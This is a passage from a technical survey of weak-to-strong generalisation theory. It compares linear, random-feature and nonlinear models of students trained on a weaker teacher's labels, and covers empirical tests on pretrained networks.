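and leaves the others untouched. With variances of *i*^(−2) and an initial step size of 0.1, a million labels cover the first 13 directions and 100 million cover the first 101. A student trained in this way filters out the part of the teacher's noise that lies beyond the cut-off, which the paper calls spectral denoising. More labels move the cut-off further down, so someone with many weak labels could reduce the step size to keep the filter in place.

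### A better rate or a better constant

A student can improve on its teacher's error L by a constant factor, for example by always halving it, or it can improve the rate, for example by reaching an error of L². In the second case, the student's relative advantage grows as the teacher gets better. If correct labels would bring the student's error to zero, halving the teacher's error gives a PGR of 0.5 for every teacher, while squaring it gives a PGR of 1 − L, which is 0.9 at L = 0.1 and 0.99 at L = 0.01.

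The rate improves when the share of the teacher's error that the student can filter out approaches 100% as the teacher improves. This happens in random-feature networks, because the teacher's underestimate of the truth shrinks like L² and nearly all the remaining error is spurious. With a plain ridge penalty and equal variances, the share does not approach 100%, because the student can only shrink everything at once and a good teacher's estimate needs hardly any shrinking.

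Other work on this question uses ridge regression. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi's summary, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) looked for the labelling model that best trains a minimum-norm student. They compared the result with training on true labels, which is a different test from outperforming the teacher. A student might do better than it would have with true labels and still fail to beat an excellent labelling model.

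Wu and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper from Wu and Sahai's, studied random-feature networks with a ridge penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that error falls with better exponents when one chooses the number of labels, the width and the penalty together. Once the penalty is right, more labels and more width generally help. Too many labels can remove the whole gain for an unpenalised student, but a suitable penalty limits how much the student fits the teacher's errors, so the number of labels no longer has to be restricted for that purpose.

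### A model in which fine-tuning falls short

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about training on weak labels in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. Their strong model initially mixes several ways of answering, which they call concepts, in fixed proportions. The aim is to make it use only one, for instance to answer in the voice of a pirate without losing its knowledge of the facts. The teacher uses the right concept but distorts it, like a small model that talks like a pirate but gets the facts wrong.

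Mathematically, each concept is a linear function of the input, and the concepts' weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Fine-tuning fits the weak labels while a second term in the objective, of strength η, pulls the student towards its original mixture. With unlimited labels and suitable units for η, the result is

student = (teacher + η · original mixture) / (1 + η).

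Both ingredients are wrong, and averaging them does not generally give the right answer. Somerstep and colleagues proved a lower bound on the student's error that stays above zero however many weak labels there are.

The student can still outperform its teacher under this bound. Suppose there are four concepts in equal proportions, and the teacher's weight vector has length 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the right concept. The squared distance from the right weights is 0.40 for the teacher and 0.75 for the original mixture. With the best value of η, the student's squared distance is 0.33, and more data would not reduce it further.

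This model differs from the more optimistic ones in assuming that the inputs have equal variance in all directions. The student therefore learns the teacher's distortion as fast as the right concept, so no filter based on variance can separate the two. The pull towards the original mixture doesn't separate them either, because it favours the average of the concepts over any single one. If the inputs varied much more along the concepts than along the distortion, early stopping would remove most of the distortion, as it does in random-feature networks.

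Somerstep and colleagues propose improving the labels before training on them. They put some weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt and ask it to answer a new question in the same way. The strong model's answers then become the training labels. In one example, the teacher, Falcon-7B, answered a question about a film role in pirate style but named the wrong actor, and GPT-3.5 named the right one in the same style.

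In the theory, the strong model treats the examples as evidence about which concept to use. The weight of concept *k* is proportional to its original share times

exp(−Σ (weak label − prediction of concept *k*)²),

summed over the examples. The distorted labels are still closer to the right concept than to any other. With a correlation of 0.8, ten examples typically favour it over each alternative by about 200 to 1. With a correlation of only 0.1, the same odds take 80 examples.

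Refinement works because the strong model can only answer with its own concepts, which don't include the teacher's distortion. It therefore turns errors that the student could fit into errors that it can't. This requires the strong model to already have the right concept and to weigh the examples in its prompt roughly as the formula does. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that one of their assumptions about this weighing, that the model treats the examples as independent, is strong.

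### The models compared

The table includes the models from the previous sections. L is the teacher's squared error when the average square of the truth is 1.

| Model | Task | Source of the student's advantage | Role of the number of weak labels | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Sahai | classification | features that favour the truth, and too few labels to copy the teacher | has to pass a threshold; imitation as it approaches the number of features | from near chance to near 100% accuracy |
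| Charikar and colleagues | regression | inability to represent some of the teacher's errors | more labels reduce sampling error | at least the misfit, if the student can express the truth |
| Lang and colleagues | classification | similar inputs get the same label | does not appear in the bound | depends on how the teacher's errors are arranged |
| Dong and colleagues | regression | little overlap between the two models' features | more labels average out errors outside the overlap | variance falls towards the share of the teacher's directions that overlap |
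| Moniri and Hassani, plain penalty | regression | a penalty that the teacher lacked | with fewer labels than features, only bad teachers can be improved on | at best from L to L/(1 + L) for an unpenalised teacher with more labels than features |
| Moniri and Hassani, weighted penalty | regression | a penalty that suits the task | more labels lose less of the truth | can exceed the best plainly penalised teacher |
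| Medvedev and colleagues | regression | greater width and early stopping | unlimited | from L to L² for linear units and L^1.49 for ReLU |
| Oliveira and Paquette | regression | greater width and early stopping | unlimited | from L to order L² for a single harmonic |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, same features | regression | too few labels to copy the teacher | has to be below the number of features, and often above a minimum | falls to zero as labels approach features |
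| Zeinalpour and Najafi, random features | regression | too few labels or units to copy the teacher | limited range if labels are the bottleneck, otherwise a minimum | depends on both resources |
| *What Makes a Strong Model?* | regression | a single pass that ends before low-variance directions are learned | sets the length of training | depends on how the variances fall off |
| Somerstep and colleagues | regression | a pull towards the original model, or refined labels | unlimited labels do not remove the error of plain fine-tuning | limited for plain fine-tuning, larger with refinement |

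## From linear students to trained nonlinear networks

Nearly all the students so far learn only the weights on fixed features. A real network also changes its features as it trains, so it can build a feature it lacked at the start or lose one it had. Results about models with fixed features may therefore not hold for real networks.

Benign overfitting, at least, also occurs in nonlinear networks. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) proves this for two-layer networks whose first-layer weights move far from their starting values, so the linear approximation for small weight changes does not apply. The inputs form two clusters centred at +μ and −μ in *d* dimensions, and a small share of the *n* labels is wrong. The network fits every label, but its error against the true labels is at most of order exp(−*n*‖μ‖⁴/(C*d*)), where C is a constant. The exponent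 contains the same ratio as the linear calculation, with ‖μ‖² in place of the favoured variance. The wrong labels may depend on the inputs, so the theorem also covers labels from a fixed teacher that is rarely wrong. However, a linear classifier could separate the two clusters just as well.

### A task that a linear teacher can only partly learn

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun study a task in which the student has to learn something the teacher cannot. Each input consists of three patches in random order. Two contain signals that depend on the class, and the third contains Gaussian noise. Each class has an easy signal, the vector μ, and a hard signal, the vector ν. In a picture of a dog, for example, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. The easy signal always has the same sign, but the hard signal appears as ν or −ν with equal probability. An input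 can contain only easy signals, only hard signals, or one of each.

The teacher is a linear convolutional network. It multiplies each of the three patches by the same weight vector and adds up the results, so it cannot use the hard signals to classify inputs. If an input contains ν and −ν, their contributions cancel and the noise decides the teacher's prediction. If an input contains ν twice, an equally likely input of the same class contains −ν twice and has the noise reversed. The teacher gives these two inputs opposite scores, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Any linear teacher is therefore wrong on exactly half of the hard-only inputs.

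The student is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units and a separate set of filters for each class. A ReLU filter responds only to patches that overlap positively with it, so one filter can detect ν and another −ν, and both can count as evidence for the same class. Two filters per class, μ + ν and μ − ν, are enough for perfect accuracy.

The student can also represent the teacher exactly. Since ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*) = *t*, a filter *w* for one class and a filter −*w* for the other reproduce the linear score. So, as in Wu and Sahai's model, the student's advantage does not come from being unable to copy the teacher's errors.

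The student starts with small random filters and learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals. The teacher labels these inputs correctly because it can use the easy signal, so the student trains on the hard signal with a correct label.

Suppose that 40 of 100 inputs contain only easy signals, 30 contain only hard signals and 30 contain both. Hard signals then occur 90 times, twice in each hard-only input and once in each mixed input. The 30 occurrences in mixed inputs have correct labels. Of the 60 in hard-only inputs, 30 have correct labels and 30 have wrong ones, so these cancel on average. This leaves the student with a net 30 correctly labelled occurrences.

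This teacher contributes no information about the hard signals, whereas Wu and Sahai's teacher has learned a little about the true direction. The student can learn the hard signals only because they occur alongside signals the teacher has learned.

### Few labels: the linear threshold returns

Oh, Song and Yun prove different results for small and large numbers of weak labels. In the data-scarce regime, the student fits each label mainly by memorising the noise patch of that input. It reaches an arbitrarily low training loss, and what happens on new inputs depends on the quantity

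*m* · p_both² · ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴*d*),

where *m* is the number of weak labels, p_both is the share of inputs with both signals, ‖ν‖ is the length of a hard signal, σ² is the variance of the noise in each direction and *d* is the dimension of a patch. If this quantity is above a certain constant, overfitting is benign, and the error on hard-only inputs falls exponentially as the quantity grows. If it is below another constant, overfitting is harmful, and the student misclassifies hard-only inputs often enough to add at least 0.12 · p_hard to its total error, where p_hard is their share of all inputs.

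The earlier sketch for linear classifiers explains this formula. The student's filters are roughly sums of training patches. After the hard-only labels cancel, about p_both · *m* copies of the hard signal remain, so the response to a hard signal in a new input is about p_both · *m* · ‖ν‖². The new input's noise patch overlaps with each of the *m* memorised noise patches by about σ²√*d*, with random signs, so the contamination is about √*m* · σ²√*d*. The quantity in the theorem is the square of the ratio of the signal response to the contamination.

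With σ set to 1, this matches the linear condition that λ_F²·*m*·ρ² be much larger than *d*. The squared length of the hard signal replaces the favoured variance λ_F, and p_both replaces the alignment ρ. In both models, a student that fails can succeed when given more weak labels. The linear student must also distinguish the true direction from *s* − 1 other favoured ones, which has no counterpart here because there are only four signal vectors.

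The error falls much faster than in the linear model, where it shrinks as a small inverse power of the number of examples. Some Gaussian inputs always lie close to the boundary between the classes, whereas the signals here have a fixed length.

The two theorems also cover very different teachers. Wu and Sahai focus mainly on teachers close to chance. Oh, Song and Yun require inputs with both signals to be much more common than hard-only ones. Their teacher's total error is about half the share of hard-only inputs, or 0.5 · p_hard, so the teacher must already be quite accurate. When overfitting is harmful, their lower bound on the student's error is less than a quarter of the teacher's error, so the theorem does not rule out a modest gain over the teacher.

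### Many labels: early success and later decline

In the data-abundant regime, p_both · *m* · ‖ν‖² is much larger than σ²*d*. The linear theorem does not cover this regime because it assumes that λ_F·*m* is much smaller than *d*. Here the student learns the signals faster than it memorises the noise. Oh, Song and Yun prove that at some early point in training the student assigns every training input to its true class, even where the teacher's label is wrong. Its error on new inputs at that point has the same exponential bound as in benign overfitting.

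When they continued training in simulations, accuracy often fell to the teacher's level or below. They have not proved that this must happen, but they offer an explanation based on the logistic loss. This loss scales each training example's contribution to the gradient by 1/(1 + e^*z*), where *z* is the student's score in favour of the given label. Examples whose labels the student contradicts therefore affect the weights much more than those it already fits.

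In the example with 100 inputs, all scores are close to zero at the start and every example has a pull of 0.5. The net pull towards the hard signals is (60 − 30) × 0.5 = 15. Suppose that after some training the student's scores favour the true class by 5 on mixed inputs and by 2 on hard-only ones. The pull of a mixed input has dropped to 0.007. A hard-only input has a pull of 0.12 if its label is correct and 0.88 if it is wrong. The net pull is now

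30 × 0.007 + 30 × 0.12 − 30 × 0.88 ≈ −23,

so training starts to undo what the student has learned about the hard signals. The mixed inputs do not prevent this because the easy signal is enough to fit their labels.

With few labels, the student avoids this problem by memorising. The noise patches let it fit wrong labels about as quickly as correct ones, so no group of examples dominates. The proof by Frei and colleagues relies on a similar balance, in which the loss on every example falls at roughly the same rate.

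Long training can also hurt students that don't learn features. The random-feature students of Medvedev and colleagues have to stop early, but they train on unlimited inputs. In the model of Oh, Song and Yun, the student has a finite set of labels, and whether fitting all of them is harmful depends on how many there are.

### The experiments

Oh, Song and Yun simulated the model with patches of 2,000 dimensions and the proportions used in the example above. Hard signals had length 0.35, easy signals had length 0.4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, so a noise patch had a length of about 4.5. The teacher trained on 5,000 true labels and reached 85.1% accuracy on new inputs. This is about the limit for a linear teacher, which gets half of the 30% of inputs that have only hard signals wrong and so has an expected accuracy of at most 85%. The student had 50 filters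 for each class. The second column in the table gives the boundary quantity for these settings.

| Weak labels | Boundary quantity | Fit to the weak labels | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | perfect | close to the teacher's 85.1% |
| 2,000 | 14 | improves before test accuracy does | ends above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | at first about equal to the teacher's accuracy, then rises | nearly perfect early on, then falls |

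With 20,000 labels, the student's early fit to the weak labels is imperfect because roughly 15% of those labels are wrong, and a student that classifies every input correctly disagrees with them.

The results follow the predicted pattern, but the settings do not satisfy the theorems' conditions. The theorems require many more dimensions than weak labels and far more mixed inputs than hard-only ones, whereas the simulation uses equal numbers of mixed and hard-only inputs. The run with 2,000 labels is supposed to illustrate the data-scarce regime, but with all constants and logarithms set to one, that regime ends at about 114 labels and the data-abundant regime starts at about 544. Larger constants would make the data-scarce regime end even earlier. The simulation therefore suggests that the behaviour extends beyond the proven range, but it does not test where the regimes begin and end.

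A second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Oh, Song and Yun dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard signals, and filled the image borders with noise. Each input was a pair of digits, both even or both odd, and the task was to say which. The teacher was a small network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation of the student's accuracy in the last column.

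| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 1.3 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 2.7 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 1.2 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests. But the variation between runs is about as large as the gains, so five runs are too few to establish the decline.

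### Pretraining as a starting point

The student in these experiments starts from random weights, and its advantage comes from its architecture. Large language models usually have much the same architecture as their weak teachers but differ in size and in what they learned before training on weak labels. Two theories from 2026 attribute the student's advantage to pretraining.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the teacher and the student to a single nonlinear unit each. The true output for an input *x* is *f*(*v*·*x*), where *v* is a unit vector and *f* is a known function. The teacher and student use the same *f*, but each has its own direction in place of *v*. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is higher. The spike represents the main concept in the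 pretraining data and lies close to *v*.

The function *f* has no linear or quadratic trend, which makes *v* hard to find from scratch. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with *v*. For a cubic function of this kind, the average pull towards *v* is proportional to the square of the cosine, so it starts at about 0.0001 of its full strength and is outweighed by random variation between examples. Yao and colleagues adapt a theorem by Jones-McCormick and colleagues to show that a randomly started student makes no progress if the number of examples is only proportional to the number of dimensions. This holds even with correct labels, so such a student does worse than any teacher whose direction has a fixed positive cosine with *v*.

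In the model, pretraining consists of finding the spike by principal component analysis on unlabelled inputs. The student starts from that direction and uses the weak labels to choose between it and its opposite. If the starting direction is close enough to *v*, the student is in a region where the loss is curved like a bowl around the truth. The main theorem states that it then stays in this region with high probability. Its expected squared distance from *v* is bounded by a quantity that moves from 2 − 2τ towards

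7δG/κ + 2φ²/κ²,

where τ is the cosine with *v* at the edge of the region, κ is the curvature of the bowl, δ is the step size, G measures the randomness of the individual training steps, and φ is a limit on how far the teacher's errors can shift the average step.

The theorem shows that a student that starts close to *v* stays close when trained on faulty labels, but it does not show that weak labels make the student better than its teacher. At the teacher's own direction, the student would fit the weak labels perfectly and the average step would be zero, so the limit φ must be at least as large as the pull that correct labels would exert there. If the teacher is inside the region, that pull is at least κ times the teacher's distance from *v*. The term 2φ²/κ² is then at least twice the teacher's squared distance, so the long-run bound on the student's error is larger than the teacher's actual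 error. If the teacher is outside the region, the student was already closer to the truth when training began.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. For three example functions, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, so pretraining must nearly solve the task by itself. The derivatives of *f* must be bounded, which rules out *z*³ − 3*z*, a cubic the paper gives as an example of a hard function. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that the paper also mentions, has bounded derivatives but a linear trend.

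The simulations suggest that the region can extend further, to about 50 degrees. When the cosine between the starting direction and the true direction was 0.1, the student never outperformed its teacher. At 0.7 or above, its error quickly fell below the teacher's, levelled off, and then slowly rose back towards it. The theorem doesn't describe this rise, but it is to be expected when both models have the same form, since the teacher's direction fits the weak labels perfectly.

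Yao and colleagues then followed real models through pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with billion-parameter models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B as teachers. The tasks were to predict which chatbot replies people would judge helpful or harmless. The earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did worse than their teachers. In later checkpoints, accuracy rose above the teacher's and then fluctuated around a plateau.

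Because these students were linear classifiers on frozen networks, the experiment does not test the paper's account of nonlinear training. It does support the view that pretraining supplies useful features, which is also an assumption of the linear toy models. The students' accuracy was closely related to how well a linear classifier could perform the task using the same network's features, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. That classifier's performance was a better predictor than pretraining loss, which is unsurprising because the students were also linear classifiers on the same features.

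Yao and colleagues call pretraining an essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong generalisation, but only for language models. They accept that in other settings, including random-feature networks and the convolutional model of Oh, Song and Yun, a student can outperform its teacher without pretraining.

### Finding a feature within a known subspace

The model of Yao and colleagues requires pretraining to find the right direction almost exactly. Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume less in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student is a two-layer network that predicts a reward made up of several tasks, each depending on one direction of the input. For each task, pretraining identifies an *s*-dimensional subspace that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The student has a separate group of neurons for each task. The teacher is a small network that specialises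 in a single task and has nearly learned that task's direction.

The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the subspace for that task, and the teacher scores them. Before training on a score *z*, the student limits the size of *z* and replaces it with *z*·e^*z*. This transformation matters because the teacher's scores may have no quadratic trend. For example, the polynomial *t*⁴ − 6*t*² + 3 has none, but its square does, and *z*·e^*z* contains a *z*² term. With this polynomial and the original scores, a neuron's pull towards the right direction would be proportional to the cube of the cosine between the two. After the transformation, the pull is proportional to the cosine itself, which makes it roughly 128 times stronger for a random starting direction in 128 dimensions, where the cosine is about 0.09.

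Awano and Suzuki prove that a fixed share of the student's neurons for the task learn the right direction after about *s*^(3/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,024 input dimensions, 128-dimensional subspaces and the polynomial above, this is about 1,400 examples, ignoring constants. By their estimate, training the teacher takes about 134 million. They also prove that the neurons for other tasks keep their directions, provided those tasks have enough neurons or a small enough weight in the reward.

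Awano and Suzuki count the student as better than the teacher because it learns the new task while keeping skills that the teacher never had. This differs from the usual sense of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which the student does better than the teacher on the task they share. The proof does not show that, because it bounds the student's error on the target direction only down to a floor set by the teacher's error.

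They contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, where neurons for related tasks turn towards the new task and lose their old directions. In their simulation, the directions for the two tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.3. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the successful neurons for the new task had reached a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with its direction, and the neurons for the old task had hardly moved. With ordinary fine-tuning, the neurons for the new task had still not converged after 20 million steps, while the neurons for the old task had reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the new direction.

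However, the two procedures differ in more than the source of the labels, because ordinary fine-tuning used inputs from all directions and untransformed labels. A perfect teacher, queried in the same way as the weak one, would give at least as good a guarantee. The benefit therefore comes from the choice of inputs and the transformation, and weak labels are useful because the weak teacher can label any input the student generates.

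Burns and colleagues improved their results by first training the large model on unlabelled text related to the task. Awano and Suzuki suggest that this may have helped by concentrating the model's own outputs on the relevant subspace. They add that it could also pull neurons for other tasks towards that subspace, which would weaken the protection against forgetting.

The analysis covers only the directions of the neurons, not the output layer that combines them into a reward. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting this layer to the teacher's scores in the standard way would push the output weights for all other tasks towards zero, because the scores contain no information about those tasks. The student would then stop using its old features, even though it still had them.

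## What the linear models predict about large pretrained networks

Applying Wu and Sahai's theorem to a pretrained network requires assuming that training changes only the weights on fixed features and that there are more features than weak labels. It also requires assuming that a few directions have much higher variance than the rest and that the true label lies along them. Researchers have measured some of these properties directly. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments that test whether real students behave as the linear models predict.

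### Fixed features

The linear models assume that features are fixed. This is exactly true for a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the activations of a frozen network. For full fine-tuning, the assumption depends on a linear approximation for small weight changes, which uses the gradients of the network's output as features. The inner products between these gradients form the neural tangent kernel. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), the approximation provably holds throughout training for randomly initialised networks of infinite width with squared loss. For pretrained language models, the support is only empirical.

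In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate the linear approximation is for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to some of them. They also added a penalty of adjustable strength that pulled the parameters back towards their starting values. The table compares the fine-tuned model with its linear approximation.

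| Task | Penalty | Distance the parameters moved | KL divergence from the linear version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | none | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| Grammaticality | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| Grammaticality | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| Sentiment | none | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| Sentiment | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| Sentiment | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

For a single prediction, a divergence of 0.54 is about the difference between a probability of 90% and one of 40%, which is enough to change the predicted class. On the sentiment task, a penalty of 10 cut the distance the parameters moved by a factor of seven but reduced the divergence by only a fifth. The linear version can therefore be only a rough approximation even when the parameters stay close to their starting point. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues claim only that a penalty can bring fine-tuning closer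 to the linear regime, and they note that fine-tuning did not always behave linearly in earlier experiments by Malladi and colleagues.

Burns et al. and Yao et al. also found weak-to-strong gains with linear probes, so the gains do not require full fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore test the linear models on frozen networks, though the size of the effect may differ when the whole network is fine-tuned.

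### High-variance directions

Where Wu and Sahai's theorem applies, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are nearly equal. For 32 inputs from the worked example with 100 million features, the largest eigenvalue would be less than 1.01 times the smallest.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues calculated this ratio for the gradient features of RoBERTa-base, also with 32 inputs. Across four tasks and several choices of which layers to train, it ranged from about 10 to 11,600. They added a small constant to every eigenvalue, which lowers the ratio, so the actual spectra are more uneven.

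These figures support the assumption that a few directions dominate, but they suggest that real networks lie outside the theorem's range. One reason for caution is that gradients do not average to zero, so a component common to all inputs produces a large eigenvalue without helping to tell the inputs apart. If the dominant directions are this strong, the earlier calculation with the factor λ/(λ + *b*) is the better guide. It implies that the student learns its strongest directions almost completely, including the teacher's errors along them.

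There is less evidence on whether the true label lies along the strong directions. Yao and colleagues found that their students' accuracy was closely related to that of probes trained on correct labels. This does not settle the question, because a probe trained on plenty of correct labels can learn a low-variance direction that a student trained on few weak labels would not.

Yao and colleagues also directly varied the alignment between the true direction and the main direction of the inputs, from a cosine of 0 to 1, in a simulation with 200 dimensions. They fixed the teacher's cosine with the true direction at 0.5. After 30 training steps, the student outperformed the teacher only when the alignment was above a threshold. At an alignment of 0.1, the student failed however strong the main direction was.

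This confirms the reasoning but not the premise. One could measure κ for a real network by training a classifier on plentiful correct labels and calculating the share of its score's variance that comes from the strong directions. In the toy model, κ limited the student's accuracy.

### More features than labels

The linear models assume both fixed features and overparameterisation, which often do not occur together when a large pretrained network is trained on weak labels. Full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters adjusts far more weights than there are weak labels, but the model is only roughly linear. A linear probe on the same model keeps the features fixed but has only a few thousand weights. Many datasets have more examples than that, so probes are often not overparameterised.

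The number of weights also exaggerates how overparameterised a model is, because what counts is R, the effective number of weak directions.

Many student models do not fit every label they are trained on. Yao and colleagues, for example, trained their students for a single pass through the data to limit overfitting. When a student does not fit every label, benign overfitting in the strict sense does not occur, though early stopping can produce a similar gain.

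Burns and colleagues ran an experiment in which they gave the teacher only part of the student's representation. This setup is close to the subset ensemble, but with real features. Repeating it with far fewer labels than features would be a good test of the theorem.

### A measure from the two models' representations

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) derives a formula for how much a student loses by learning from weak labels. It assumes fixed features and divides each representation into a principal part and a remainder. In the principal part, the training inputs are a reliable sample of the population. The remainder is either small or spread so evenly that it hardly distinguishes one input from another.

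For *m* weak labels, let K be the table of inner products between the principal parts of the inputs' representations, and let

P = (K/*m*) · (K/*m* + *b*·I)⁻¹,

where *b* combines any explicit penalty with the regularising effect of the remainder. P multiplies a pattern of labels by λ/(λ + *b*) along each eigenvector of K/*m*. Let P_w be this matrix for the teacher, P_s the one for the student, and *y* the list of correct labels. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and those it would have made after training on correct labels is then approximately

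‖P_s(I − P_w)*y*‖² / *m*.

I − P_w isolates what the teacher cannot learn, and P_s determines how much of this the student inherits as error. Suppose the labels follow a single pattern, of which the teacher learns half. If the student's factor is 0.9, it inherits 45% of the pattern as error, and the squared difference is 0.20. If its factor is 0.1, it inherits 5%, and the squared difference is 0.0025. However, the second student would learn only 10% of the pattern even from correct labels. The formula measures how far the student falls short of what it would learn from correct labels, so a small value does not imply an accurate student.

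Wu and Sahai's theorem requires λ_F·*m* to be much smaller than *d*. Xue and colleagues' main Gaussian example covers the opposite case, where λ_F·*m* is at least on the order of *d*. This case seems closer to the uneven spectra measured in RoBERTa.

Their case of benign overfitting shows what the formula implies. The true label *y* is a standard Gaussian number. The teacher has one strong feature, √0.6·*y* + √0.4·ζ, where ζ is unrelated noise, and the student's one strong feature is *y* itself. Both also have a very large number of weak noise features. The teacher learns to predict

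0.6·*y* + 0.49·ζ,

so its squared error is 0.4² + 0.49², or 0.4. The student fits these predictions almost perfectly on its training inputs, using its weak features to memorise the ζ part. On new inputs the weak features contribute almost nothing, and the student predicts 0.6·*y*, with an error of 0.16. The sign of its score is always right, compared with 78% of the time for the teacher.

The error falls from L to L², the same limit as with early stopping in random-feature networks. This student has an advantage over Wu and Sahai's because its features do not include ζ. If ζ were a second strong feature, the student would copy the teacher completely and have an error of 0.4.

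The correct labels are unknown in practice, so Xue and colleagues bound the squared difference from above using the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any vector of labels. They tested whether this factor predicts the student's error when the student stays the same and the teacher varies.

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | Trained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | three molecular properties | linear layer |
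| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | two datasets of moral judgements | linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | whole model |

They report strong rank correlations in all three settings. Among the smaller language models, the size of the representation predicted the student's error poorly, but the measure still predicted it well. A fully fine-tuned model has no fixed features to put into the formula, so they used the model's activations from before fine-tuning. The correlation persisted, which is some evidence that a fixed-feature theory is useful even when the features change.

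For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of the calculation's adjustable settings on each dataset and reported the best one, which they could identify only by knowing the students' true errors. But the correlation was still around 0.6 in the worst case.

A more serious limitation is that the test predicts the student's error, not its improvement over the teacher. A teacher with a better representation leaves a smaller residual under I − P_w and also supplies more accurate labels, so the correlation would appear even if every student copied its teacher. Xue and colleagues compared their measure with the size of the representations, which does not rule this out. A stricter test would use equally accurate teachers whose representations overlap with the student's to different degrees.

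### Label numbers and training time

In the linear models, a student that can represent its teacher improves at first as the number of weak labels grows, then falls back to the teacher's level.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports this reversal in language models. Larger students learned from a smaller teacher on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. They outperformed the teacher only when data was limited. With more tokens, their loss rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. The paper attributes the eventual imitation to the larger model's ability to represent the teacher's function, but says this does not explain the earlier gain.

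The experiment also doesn't show whether the students learned the truth faster than the teacher's errors, as the linear models suggest. If training uses each token once, more data also mean more training steps, so either could cause the decline. Separating the two would require comparing many passes over a small set of labels with a single pass over a large set. The models that interpolate a few labels predict no decline from repeating the small set, while the early-stopping models with unlimited data make no prediction about this case.

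### When the unlabelled data differ from the teacher's training data

The toy models assume that the teacher's training inputs, the student's training inputs and the test inputs come from the same distribution. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) drops this assumption. A spurious correlation links the label to something irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph. Most pictures of water birds have water in the background, and the minority that have land are harder to classify.

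In their regression model, the minority makes up a share *a* of the teacher's labelled inputs and a share *b* of the student's unlabelled ones. Both models can represent the truth, and the teacher's errors come only from noisy labels. Suppose that the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and that weak labels are unlimited. If half of the test inputs belong to the minority, then in suitable units

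teacher's error = *p* + (0.5 − *a*)²·*M*,

student's error = 1 + (*b* − *a*)²·*M*.

Here *p* is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation of the background, and *M* measures how clearly that representation separates the two groups.

If *a* = *b*, the student always does better than the teacher. If *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.1 and *p* = 3, the result depends on *M*. With *M* = 10, the errors are 3.1 for the teacher and 1.9 for the student. With *M* = 30, they are 3.3 and 3.7, and the student stays worse than the teacher however many weak labels are added.

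The teacher's errors on the two groups tend to offset each other when the groups appear in the same proportions as in its training data. In other proportions, part of the error remains, and the student fits it using the features that matter. If the teacher was trained on skewed data, unlabelled data with a similar skew may therefore be better for the student than balanced data.

Liu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on five frozen vision networks and four image datasets. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's gain rose with the minority share in the unlabelled data. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, the student gained on all four datasets if the unlabelled data was equally skewed, and gained less as the unlabelled data became more balanced. The theory concerns regression, so its success with classifiers suggests that the effect is not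 limited to squared loss. But Liu and colleagues did not test language models or fine-tune the vision networks.

In a second round of training, Liu and colleagues kept only the examples on which the student was most confident and used a loss that penalises disagreement with a weak label less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the teacher's data were skewed and the student's balanced, the selection removed a larger fraction of the minority examples, which made the student's data more like the teacher's, but accuracy on the worst group still rose on average.

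### Errors that the student also represents strongly

Even in this model, the teacher's mistakes come from random noise in its training labels. In Wu and Sahai's model, they come from having too few labels and are spread over millions of directions that hardly affect the student. But human mistakes can be systematic. For example, raters might mistake a confident tone for accuracy, and a large language model may represent tone as strongly as accuracy.

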